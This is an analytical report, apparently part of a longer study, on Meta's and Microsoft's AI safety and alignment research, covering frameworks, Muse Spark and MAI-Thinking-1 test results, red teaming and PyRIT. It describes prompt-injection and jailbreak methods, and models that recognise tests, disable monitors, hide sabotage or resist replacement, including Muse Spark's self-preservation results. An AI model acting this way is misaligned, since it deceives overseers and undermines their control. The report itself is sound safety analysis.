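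AlignmentCheck comes closest to alignment research, because software that detects an agent drifting from its task could in principle detect an agent pursuing its own aims. But Meta built it to detect agents hijacked by outsiders and tested it on such attacks. The rest of the Llama-era work also concerns what users and attackers do with a model, or how well it codes. None of this work addresses whether Llama would mislead the people who trained it.

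### What LeCun and Zuckerberg said about catastrophe

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked him in October 2024 whether AI might soon become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S." He thought language models lacked the memory, planning and grasp of the physical world that a dangerous system would need.

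LeCun probably didn't set Meta's safety priorities. He founded its research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013, but stopped managing it in 2018, and Llama 2 and its successors came from a separate product group that he didn't run. He may have affected alignment research indirectly, since a young researcher worried about deceptive models had little reason to join a laboratory whose most famous scientist found the worry absurd. That would help explain why FAIR published little alignment research, but not why Meta had staff building guardrails for Llama and none testing it for deception.

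Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder, matters more. In June 2025 he hired Alexandr Wang to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role* relays reports that Wang complained to colleagues about Zuckerberg's "tight grip" on the company's AI work. If the reports are accurate, Zuckerberg's views probably influenced what got staff and money.

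Those views have shifted, at least in public. In 2017 Zuckerberg called people who promote doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". In July 2025, in a short statement titled *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks. But Jeon (2026) reports in *Meta lets AI safety experts go three months after hiring them*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, that Zuckerberg thinks developers, rather than regulators, should set the pace of development.

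Meta neglected catastrophic misuse less than alignment, so a general disbelief in catastrophe doesn't explain its choices. It was measuring models' willingness to help with cyberattacks in 2023, before it had any frontier safety framework to require such tests. Its February 2025 framework covered catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. This is the record we would expect if Meta's leaders thought that AI could help a terrorist but not escape its developers. That belief is narrower than the one critics usually attribute to Meta, and it fits LeCun's remarks fairly well. It is less clear whether Zuckerberg held it.

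### Openness as a safety policy

Zuckerberg argued for releasing model weights in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, he claimed that open models are inherently safer than closed ones because they are transparent, many people can examine them, and no single company ends up with too much power.

In the essay, Zuckerberg separated intentional harm, such as a criminal using a model to attack someone, from harm that nobody running the model intends. He put most of the "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity" in the unintended group, and argued that open models should be significantly safer there because outsiders can scrutinise them. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to give outsiders the weights and some tools and leave alignment research largely to them. Meta did roughly that when it made Llama Guard,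 CyberSecEval and LlamaFirewall free for other developers to use, and outside researchers studied Llama for tendencies such as power seeking.

In his July 2025 statement, Zuckerberg added that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nine months later, the company launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the decision as mainly commercial. Meta was testing paid access with selected partners and preparing to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Developers who had built projects on Llama were unhappy with the decision.

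Meta published its report on Muse Spark's behaviour within weeks of launching the model, whose weights it did not release. That timing fits the open-weights explanation, which predicts that a company will begin to publish on how its models behave once it stops releasing their weights. The launch itself can't have prompted the tests, because a programme of that size takes months to prepare. The decision to keep the weights may have come early enough to prompt them, but Meta has not said when it made that decision.

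Meta hasn't dropped the argument for openness either. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 version of its safety framework, lists inspection by outsiders as a benefit of releasing weights. Meta also writes there that loss of control may be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including use only by its own staff. By that reasoning, the Llama models needed tests for deception as much as Muse Spark did. Openness may have persuaded Meta's managers that others would do the work, but the company's later analysis doesn't support the idea that openness made the work unnecessary.

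### Safety staff before and after 2025

Meta had safety staff long before it had an alignment team. From 2019 a Responsible AI group worked mainly on fairness, privacy and transparency in the company's products. In November 2023 Meta broke up the group and moved most of its members to the generative AI product group, according to The Information, a technology news site. Llama Guard and CyberSecEval appeared the following month. The reorganisation was too recent to have caused them, but it does show that Meta did safety work close to its products.

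In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, and put Scale's founder, Wang, in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to NDTV, LeCun quit in November rather than report to Wang. Wang wasn't obviously a safety advocate. He reportedly wanted to focus on catching up with Google and OpenAI, while two senior executives wanted AI products built on data from Facebook and Instagram.

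Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, lists as its authors a new safety group, the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team", and an AI Security Team. The contact is Summer Yue, who led Scale AI's safety and evaluation laboratory before joining Meta. The new group's name covers dangerous-capability testing and red teaming as well as alignment, so it's hard to say how many of its members work mainly on alignment, or whether it counts as an alignment team in the strict sense.

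In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name any teams working mainly on technical safety research, describe their work, distinguish product safety from longer-term research, and estimate the number of technical staff. Meta gave only the two team names and a link to the Muse Spark report. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability and work against scheming, but gave no staff numbers. Z.ai, a much smaller company, reported a safety centre with more than ten technical staff and said the centre worked on immediate product safety.

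The new framework also creates a Director of Alignment and Risk, who oversees risk assessments, preparedness reports and updates to the framework. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer, the title Zuckerberg gave Wang in 2025. Meta promises the director enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". These duties are mostly risk management, and a director could carry them out well without anyone at Meta publishing a paper on how to align a model.

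### Loss of control enters the framework

The framework counts something as loss of control only if people have no feasible way to regain control and the AI system could significantly affect the real world. Meta looks at how two safeguards it relies on today could fail, rather than listing disasters that might follow. Its ability to judge a model's safety before deployment could fail if AI development outpaces its tests, or if a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it. Its ability to monitor a model in use could fail if the model disables its monitors or learns to behave well only when monitored.

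Testing begins with fairly simple capability checks, such as whether the model can reliably finish software tasks that would take a human professional two hours or more, and whether it can change its answers on a safety benchmark when testers set up an experiment to encourage that. Another check is whether it can carry out a main task and a competing side task together without doing the main task noticeably worse. A model that can do this might hide sabotage inside useful work.

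If a model passes any check, Meta moves on to harder and more realistic tests, including research tasks typical of a senior engineer at Meta and attempts to evade monitoring systems. The company also measures the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. Meta gives two example limits for this stage. A model should score at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50 per cent on Agentic Misalignment, which uses simulated workplace scenarios in which an agent can act harmfully, for instance to avoid being replaced.

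The same revision weakened Meta's commitment to halt development. Under the 2025 framework, staff were to stop developing a model that reached the "critical" risk level. The new framework replaces "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" and, at the "high" level, replaces "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". The Future of Life Institute points out that "Stop" was the only firm halt in the earlier document.

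In another respect the new rules are stricter. The 2025 version focused on models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while the new one generally covers models that could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta still says it will continue developing a critical-risk model only after it has put safeguards in place and shown that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". But Meta itself decides whether the safeguards have worked. The institute recommends that the company set up auditing for the framework, which would at least give someone else a say.

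In the framework, Meta also says it intends to work on better evaluations, stronger mitigations and monitoring of deployed models. To address loss of control, it plans research on keeping advanced models easy to monitor and on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It promises to publish a model spec describing how its models should behave, including being honest, accepting shutdown and avoiding coercive power seeking. Much of this is alignment research, but it focuses heavily on detecting misbehaviour. The plans include no interpretability programme and little about how to train models that wouldn't misbehave.

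### What the new team tested

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Attention to its safety claims at launch was mainly about misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had refused 98 per cent of requests in a test of whether it would help with biological weapons. The full report, dated 20 days later, has a chapter of about 22 pages on loss of control and one of about 44 pages on the model's behaviour. Content safety, the traditional concern of a social media company, gets about ten pages.

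Part of the behaviour chapter is alignment research. This includes tests for reward hacking, scheming and deception, and more exploratory studies, such as whether the model's actions match its stated beliefs. The chapter also covers factual errors, privacy and the variety of the model's answers. Meta compared Muse Spark with three rivals on many of the chapter's tests.

| Test | Better score | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
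|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | Higher | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| Deception (DeceptionBench) | Lower | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 25.7 |
| Reward hacking (ImpossibleBench) | Lower | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 11.8 |
| Harmful acts by an agent (Agentic Misalignment) | Lower | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
| Success of adaptive jailbreaks (StrongREJECT v2) | Lower | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
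| Success of prompt injection (AgentDojo) | Lower | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Refusal of biological weapons requests (BioTIER) | Higher | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |

The agentic misalignment score deserves more attention than the others. Muse Spark behaved badly in 47.7 per cent of the test, while two of its three rivals scored zero, and the report mentions self-preservation and resistance to being discontinued. Meta nevertheless describes these tendencies as within acceptable thresholds. The example limit in its framework is 50 per cent, which is undemanding because a model can fail almost half the time and stay within it. Meta dated the framework the day before the launch, so the dates don't show whether it chose the limit before or after it knew the score.

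Meta had published on prompt injection for more than two years, yet its model was easier to hijack than any of the three rivals. The scores are for the model without the protections Meta puts around it, and the company notes that the version on sale gave attackers fewer openings than the test did. Muse Spark came first on refusing biological weapons requests, where Meta tested the deployed system. Meta's strength was still in the layers around the model, which continue to include LlamaFirewall.

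Meta concluded that the risk of loss of control was "moderate or lower", mostly because the model wasn't capable enough. It was weak at long research projects and struggled to pursue a hidden goal without getting worse at its main task. Meta found too little evidence to conclude that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Apollo Research, an outside company that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had ever seen. The model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Meta investigated and found signs that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or decided the launch. Meta also acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make a whole set of tests look believable, and that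 tests of behaviour alone can't rule this out.

The company was less careful in its announcement. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) said that Meta's evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacks the autonomy to pose such risks. The same post says Meta used to teach models how to handle specific situations one at a time, but now turns its guidelines into general principles and trains the model on the reasons for them. Meta applied this alignment method to its trust and safety guidelines, on subjects such as content, conversational safety and political viewpoints.

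Meta relied partly on outside tests. One of them, PropensityBench, came from researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Using other people's benchmarks is normal and makes results easier to compare, but it means Meta did less new research than the report's length suggests.

Meta has since published two more reports. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, and finds the same risk levels as before. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers a more capable successor. Before adding safeguards, Meta couldn't rule out that this model had reached "high" risk in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology. Both reports include tests for loss of control, so Meta has continued to publish these tests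 since its April report.

### The Virtue AI hires

In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the start-up Virtue AI, and several of their colleagues. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*, reported that the new hires would stress-test and improve Meta's safety protocols. Axios broke the story on 25 June after obtaining an internal memo that called it "foundational" to keep AI systems safe and reliable as Meta shipped them to billions of people and built more capable agents.

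Virtue AI sold automated red teaming, guardrails and compliance tools to businesses, so its founders' expertise was closer to LlamaFirewall than to research on deceptive models. Reports differ on where the founders went within Meta. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops For Fourth Session* places all three in FAIR, while People Matters, a business publication, says that only Koyejo was to report to FAIR's head, with Li and Song reporting to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Neither account puts them under the Director of Alignment and Risk. Song also had duties beyond safety. *'The goal is not to replace humans'* (Hale, 2026) introduced her as Meta's new vice-president of AI research and reported her interest in "economically valuable" agents.

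Meta confirmed on 2 October that it was letting the group go. In *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, Gold (2026) reported that the company blamed clashing work styles. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," said Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, who added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. Gold wrote that the group had stayed four months, although the two news reports were only 14 weeks apart.

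Stone's account is the company's own, and "work styles" could mean anything from a clash of personalities to a dispute over what the group was allowed to do. The episode is weak evidence about Meta's commitment to alignment research, since these weren't primarily alignment hires and 14 weeks is too short to produce much published work. But Meta hired a well-known safety group all at once and couldn't keep it, which weakens the theory that its problem was simply a lack of recruits.

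### Why Meta's output changed

Several things happened at Meta within about a year, and each has a claim to be the cause.

| Event | What Meta published afterwards | Why the link is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Wang arrives and Meta Superintelligence Labs begins, June 2025 | Loss-of-control rules and the Muse Spark report, ten months later | Zuckerberg's statement on openness came a month after Wang |
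| LeCun leaves, November 2025 | The same documents, five months later | He didn't run the group that built Llama |
| Meta launches a model with closed weights, April 2026 | The Muse Spark report, within weeks | The tests must have begun well before the launch |
| Virtue AI's founders join, June 2026 | Nothing clearly connected to them | They left after about 14 weeks |

Meta's published papers have changed much less than its release documents, and its alignment programme is still small if judged by papers alone. The FLI count includes three Meta publications from 2026, and researchers probably began some of them before LeCun left. The count is also a poor measure of the newer alignment team, whose main known product is reports on Meta's own models.

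The explanation that best fits the evidence is that nobody in the organisation building Meta's main models had alignment as a job until people arrived from outside. Wang came from Scale AI in mid-2025, Yue had led Scale AI's safety laboratory, and the first substantial tests of a Meta model for deception and monitor evasion appeared the following spring. This also explains why the new team has mostly published evaluations, since Scale AI's researchers specialised in evaluating models. Belief in open weights explains the earlier period better, particularly why Meta gave away so many tools. Leaders' dismissal of catastrophe explains less than critics suppose, because Zuckerberg was in charge both before and after the change.

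A good argument against this conclusion is that Meta might have needed a report like this regardless of who worked there, because the law was changing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and publish transparency reports, and the Future of Life Institute notes that several companies expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If compliance was the main motive, Meta may keep testing its models thoroughly while publishing few alignment papers.

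Catching up with the leading companies is another possible cause, since Muse Spark was much closer to its rivals than the Llama models before it had been. But Zuckerberg had already claimed in his 2024 essay that Llama 3 was competitive with the most advanced models, and no comparable tests for deception followed. Meta had a team to run such tests in 2026 but not in 2024. The team's next papers would be better evidence than its reports, especially if they present new methods for aligning models rather than just more scores for Muse.

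## Microsoft's red-teaming research and its partnership with OpenAI

Microsoft employed people to attack AI systems years before it launched a leading language model of its own. It got its main models from OpenAI, under a partnership that for a time barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most mental work. The two companies revised the agreement in October 2025, and Microsoft has since set up a "superintelligence" team and released its own reasoning model. Comparing its safety publications from before and after the revision helps show whether it neglected alignment research because OpenAI was doing that work.

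### Red teaming 100 products

Microsoft's AI Red Team has published the fullest account of the company's safety testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The products included models offered through a cloud service, as well as copilots, plugins and apps that use a model.

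The team starts from a harm that could happen in the real world and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. It describes each case by the system under attack, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. For example, a scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions to someone who uses an AI assistant to summarise their email. The assistant follows the instructions and shows the user a malicious link, which could lead to stolen data. The weakness is that the model can't reliably tell instructions from the text it is supposed to summarise. This attack is called prompt injection, and Meta built LlamaFirewall to address the same problem.

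Five case studies show how broad the work is. The team found that an image-reading model was much easier to jailbreak through a picture than through text. It connected a language model to speech software to show that the combination could run a scam. It tested how a chatbot responds to people in distress, and checked an image generator for gender bias by sending each prompt 50 times. It also found an ordinary software flaw in a video-processing service, caused by an outdated component rather than the AI model.

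Many of the lessons concern method. Simple attacks written by hand often work as well as mathematically optimised ones. Attacks on a whole product find weaknesses that tests of the model alone would miss. Automation helps teams test more widely, but people still have to judge answers that depend on culture, emotion or specialist knowledge. On prompt injection, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, and that defences can reduce this risk but not remove it. The lessons come from the team's experience, and the report gives no success rates for comparing products.

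In this scheme the actor is always a person, either an attacker or an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident. The impacts are security breaches or harmful content. A model that misled its developers would not obviously fit. Bullwinkel and colleagues list deception and self-replication among the capabilities that red teams should learn to probe, but none of the five case studies deals with either.

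### A free tool for attacking models

The red team also built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, which automates much of this testing. A tester chooses an objective, such as getting a chatbot to produce hate speech. The software takes prompts from a library or generates new ones, can alter their form, and sends them to the target. A second model can score the replies, and some attack strategies use the result to decide what to try next. *PyRIT* (2024) describes the tool as independent of any particular model or platform, and reports that the team had used it in more than 100 operations, including tests of Microsoft's Copilots and of its small Phi-3 models before release. (Bullwinkel and colleagues give a lower total for operations, and the two papers may count them differently.)

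Microsoft released PyRIT as open-source software, and *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists it among the most widely adopted red-teaming frameworks, together with Meta's CyberSecEval. The test suite for MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft put on its Azure cloud service in June 2026, about 20 months after the PyRIT paper, also included attacks based on PyRIT.

### Customers or security habits

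If Microsoft does this research because customers pay for guardrails, the research should follow its products, and much of it does. In 2021 the red team worked mainly on application security. After Bing Chat launched in February 2023, Microsoft released many more AI products, and the team had to automate its testing to keep up. The team also began looking for harmful content more often. The work stays close to products because the red team finds problems and product teams are responsible for fixing them.

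The customer explanation accounts less well for how the work began. Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in 2018 from existing security red teams, before it had a chatbot business to protect. The new team looked for conventional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning systems. By 2021 Microsoft had a tool called Counterfit for attacking such systems, and one of its creators, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, later co-wrote the report on 100 products. When generative AI arrived, Microsoft already had people who knew how to break software, and it assigned them to test chatbots.

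It is unclear whether Microsoft has a commercial motive for releasing PyRIT. The tool is free and works on competitors' models, so it brings in no direct revenue. But companies may be more willing to build applications on Azure if they can test them before launch, and that would be reason enough for Microsoft to give the tool away.

The red team's thinking about alignment also comes from security. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the principle that no system is foolproof, so a defender should make an attack cost more than it is worth. They apply this to alignment by asking how expensive it is to jailbreak a model, and they reject the idea that technical breakthroughs alone could guarantee safety. The principle works well against a criminal with a limited budget, but it is much less useful if a model misbehaves whenever it detects that nobody is watching, because there is no attacker whose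 costs an engineer could raise.

The red team's security background explains its methods, and the growth in Microsoft's products explains its workload, but neither explains why Microsoft has no separate alignment group. Microsoft has one of the largest research staffs in the industry and could have hired a few dozen people to study alignment, however busy the red team was.

### What the OpenAI agreement allowed

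Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI unit. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's deal with OpenAI barred the company from doing its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also reports that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI.

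*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a six-year division of labour in which OpenAI developed frontier models and Microsoft deployed them. OpenAI also evaluated the models that Microsoft sold through its Azure OpenAI service. The paper argues that none of Microsoft's internal governance for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, applies to those models. That is probably too strong, because Microsoft has a general governance programme for every model it deploys, but it is largely true for the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires Microsoft to screen another company's model for these capabilities only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It therefore doesn't require screening for an OpenAI model that Microsoft sells with light changes.

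It made some sense for Microsoft to leave alignment to OpenAI under such an arrangement. Many alignment researchers want to study the most capable models and experiment with their training. OpenAI had those models and a large alignment research programme. A Microsoft team would have had to work with weaker models or ask OpenAI for access.

But the reported restrictions covered AGI and model size. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Microsoft had promised not to study deception or interpretability. By 2024 it was training its own small Phi models. Chen and colleagues' later experiments showed that these models are good enough for a lot of alignment research, and Microsoft could have run similar experiments itself.

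Microsoft also had a reason to do its own alignment research. Its Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, and the "Sydney" episode of 2023 showed that a partner's alignment research did not guarantee good behaviour in Microsoft's products. Microsoft expanded its red teaming in the following years, but no comparable alignment programme appeared. The partnership made it easy for Microsoft to do without an alignment team but did not force Microsoft to do so.

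The revised agreement of October 2025 removed the bar on Microsoft pursuing AGI. On 6 November Microsoft announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team, led by Suleyman. If Microsoft published little alignment research mainly because it relied on OpenAI, it should start to produce more as it trains more advanced models.

### Loss of control without a threshold

The first version of Microsoft's frontier safety framework, from February 2025, covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. In February 2026, a few months after the agreement changed, Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control, for instance through deception, so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

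Under the framework, Microsoft first runs general benchmarks on its most advanced models, in areas such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. If a model reaches frontier level, testers measure its full ability in each dangerous capability, using fine-tuning and extra tools where these help. They then rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may not deploy a model rated high or critical until safeguards have brought the rating down to medium or lower, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough. Meta revised its own framework two months later and removed a similar commitment to stop.

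The framework has a full scale for advanced autonomy, on which a model reaches "high" if it can do several days' worth of general human work and correct its own errors. But it has no ratings for loss of control, so testers have no standard for whether people could still stop a model. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to evaluate models for this risk before deployment and how much risk to accept. Meta's framework at least contains some example limits.

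The new agreement with OpenAI may have had little to do with this revision. In the framework's change log, Microsoft links the update to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to new laws in New York and California. Like Meta, Microsoft may have added loss of control to its list because of regulation, whatever its leaders thought of the risk.

### Suleyman on containment

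Suleyman speaks of catastrophe as a real possibility. When he launched the superintelligence team, he said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. He calls his approach "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays under their control. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he argues that people would have to contain and align a self-improving system "constantly, in perpetuity". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has since supported a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow frontier development, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

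He holds the unusual view that containment should come before alignment. In January 2026 he wrote on X that the industry had the order wrong by concentrating on alignment. NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control* explains that by containment he means setting enforceable limits on what an AI system can do, and by alignment he means getting the system to share human values and act in people's interests. He argued that alignment without containment amounts to "asking nicely".

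A leader with this view might fund monitors, permissions and secure test environments before funding research on models' goals. That work would closely resemble the security work Microsoft was already doing. A company could therefore publish little alignment research even though its AI chief is seriously worried about losing control, contrary to the simple version of the leadership explanation.

There is a good case for Suleyman's ordering, because a firm limit on what a system can reach protects people whatever the system's goals are, and nobody yet knows how to verify those goals. But enforcing limits on a capable model also requires some ability to tell whether it is hiding something. This is difficult, as Apollo Research found when it tested Muse Spark and the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. If a model behaves well only when it expects monitoring, the monitoring can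 make it look safer than it is. Containment on Suleyman's terms therefore still needs research on detecting deception, and his views don't give Microsoft a reason to avoid that research.

In September 2026, Microsoft's AI chief criticised Anthropic for including speculation about Claude's inner life in the documents it uses to train the model. Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic’s AI consciousness training could have ‘disastrous’ impact* reports his view that such language could weaken human control over superintelligent AI. His own team could test this by training two copies of one model, one with the language and one without, and comparing how readily each accepts correction or shutdown. The experiment would make a useful alignment paper, and Microsoft now has the models and computing power to run it.

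### What the new team has published

Suleyman staffed the superintelligence team partly from within, with Karén Simonyan, Microsoft AI's chief scientist, and other senior researchers shifting their focus to it. He also wanted people with "more fundamental research capabilities", he said in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). That description fits researchers who make models more capable as well as it fits alignment researchers. Microsoft has not announced an alignment hire as prominent as the departures and arrivals that made news at OpenAI and Anthropic.

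The first big release came on 2 June 2026, when *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) introduced seven models for reasoning, coding, images and speech. The main one, MAI-Thinking-1, is a medium-sized reasoning model that Microsoft trained from scratch, without using the outputs of other companies' models. Suleyman promised detailed safety and technical reports.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* opens with the advantages of buying through Azure, such as a single licence and simpler billing. Its section on safety techniques is two sentences long and refers readers to the technical report for evaluations of "model safety and alignment". That report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), treats safety as a question of what users ask for. It describes the main difficulty as balancing refusing requests for safety against complying with them to be helpful.

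Over 15 rounds of testing, internal red teamers ran more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy areas, each five to ten conversational turns long. The developers fed the failures back into training and reported that jailbreaks then succeeded about 44 per cent less often and attacks involving mental health about 20 per cent less often. Microsoft's company-wide AI Red Team and outside contractors ran further tests and found that the model would produce material in several less widely used languages that it reliably refused to produce in English. Extra training closed a significant part of that gap.

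Microsoft AI also compared the model with three rivals on about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Kind of jailbreak | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change to a harmful request | 4.4 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Several changes combined | 17.6 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
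| Attacks that adapt or continue over several turns | 26.8 | 32.3 | 25.1 | 26.4 |

This is a good result for a new laboratory's first reasoning model, as expected from a company with years of red-teaming practice. The rivals' scores include the effects of any filters their makers apply, which may put Microsoft at a disadvantage in the comparison. However, Microsoft ran the test itself and built its own set of prompts.

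The report has much less on what the model might do of its own accord. Microsoft AI evaluated honesty as one of the model's general abilities. But the internal red teamers did not test the model as an agent using tools, although Microsoft sells it for coding work in which it edits files and runs tests. Microsoft AI also considered structured tests for dangerous capabilities out of scope for the release. Meta's report on Muse Spark, published two months earlier, has a chapter on loss of control.

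Microsoft's own rules may not have required it to do more. The framework requires screening for models covered by the new frontier AI laws. The main training of MAI-Thinking-1 took about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the standard rule of thumb of six per active parameter per token. That is somewhat below the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, although reinforcement learning will have added to the total. The model is also less capable than the leading ones, so loss of control may have seemed a distant concern. If so, Microsoft's treatment of later models will be better evidence of its intentions.

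### A code of conduct for future models

On 14 September 2026 the team published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which is much closer to alignment. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It requires MAI models to accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and to stay within the scope people have authorised. Customers can adjust much of a model's behaviour but can't switch off these requirements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026).

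Models must also keep their reasoning and their messages to other AI systems understandable to people, so that researchers or automated monitors can follow what they are doing. A model should abandon any task it can't finish without breaking a rule. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), Microsoft accepts that its models may be less general, less autonomous or less capable as a result.

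Microsoft has begun a programme of evaluations to go with the code. The first version covers 15 behaviours, such as transparency and support for human autonomy, and breaks each one down into smaller features that a tester can score. In one scenario, a model has to halt a file transfer without deciding on its own to undo the steps already completed. The sample cases are conversations that Microsoft generated with MAI-Thinking-1. They can show whether a model can identify the right response, but they are weaker evidence of what an agent would do with real files, a goal and some indication that nobody was checking.

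Microsoft has not trained any of its current models on the code, but expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Alignment requires writing down what a model should do, but the hard research problem is training a model to do it and checking that the training worked. As of early October 2026, the team is known for its models, its technical report and the code. If its members have published a paper on an alignment method, it has attracted little attention.

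### Work that the tallies may miss

Microsoft's alignment output could be larger than it looks, because nobody has counted it properly. The FLI count leaves Microsoft out, AI Lab Watch's score covers more than publications, and Strauss and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of the company's safety papers. Microsoft Research, a laboratory separate from Suleyman's group, produces most of the company's academic-style papers, and at least some of its many AI papers probably deal with interpretability or oversight.

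An alignment team differs from individual researchers publishing scattered papers because it takes results from one experiment into the next and can influence how its company trains models. The known links between Microsoft Research and the red team concern subjects other than alignment, such as how chatbots should treat people in distress. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) has a similar emphasis, with highlights that include a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities, training to help older people avoid AI-assisted fraud, and better performance in neglected languages.

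Microsoft may also be doing some work it hasn't published. It writes in its framework that it is researching ways to test for loss of control and is invested in research on longer-term capabilities. If that research exists on any scale, papers or detailed evaluations should follow. For now, Microsoft's statement is very weak evidence of such research.

### The explanation that fits best

Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI is the most convincing reason why it built no visible alignment programme before late 2025. Microsoft couldn't train the most advanced models, while OpenAI could and already had alignment researchers. Microsoft's security teams shaped the safety research it did do, and customer demand for AI products gave those teams more and more to test. Dismissing catastrophic risk explains very little, at least since Suleyman arrived.

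This account is incomplete, because Microsoft had plenty of researchers and, by 2024, suitable small models of its own, so OpenAI's involvement didn't prevent it from doing some alignment research. Under the customer explanation, the partnership was merely convenient, and Microsoft wouldn't have funded research without a product attached anyway. The record up to 2025 doesn't rule that out. The MAI-Thinking-1 report supports it slightly, because it was mostly about refusals and jailbreaks even though Microsoft had its new freedom by then. But the team was only seven months old and its model wasn't among the most capable, which weakens this evidence.

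If Microsoft trains models close to the frontier through 2027 and 2028 and still publishes nothing substantial on deception, oversight or interpretability, reliance on OpenAI will no longer be a good explanation, and commercial priorities will look like a better one. The account would also be wrong if Microsoft Research turned out to have a large body of earlier alignment work, because there would then be little gap to explain. The first sign to look for is whether Microsoft, after training a model on its code of conduct, publishes tests of how well the code works, including cases where the model breaks the rules.

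## Amazon's guardrail research and its cloud business

Like Microsoft, Amazon runs a large cloud business and partners with a company that does a lot of alignment research, in this case Anthropic. It also trains its own Nova models and sells them alongside other developers' models through Bedrock, a service of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). If customers who pay for guardrails determine what a company researches, the effect should be easy to see at Amazon.

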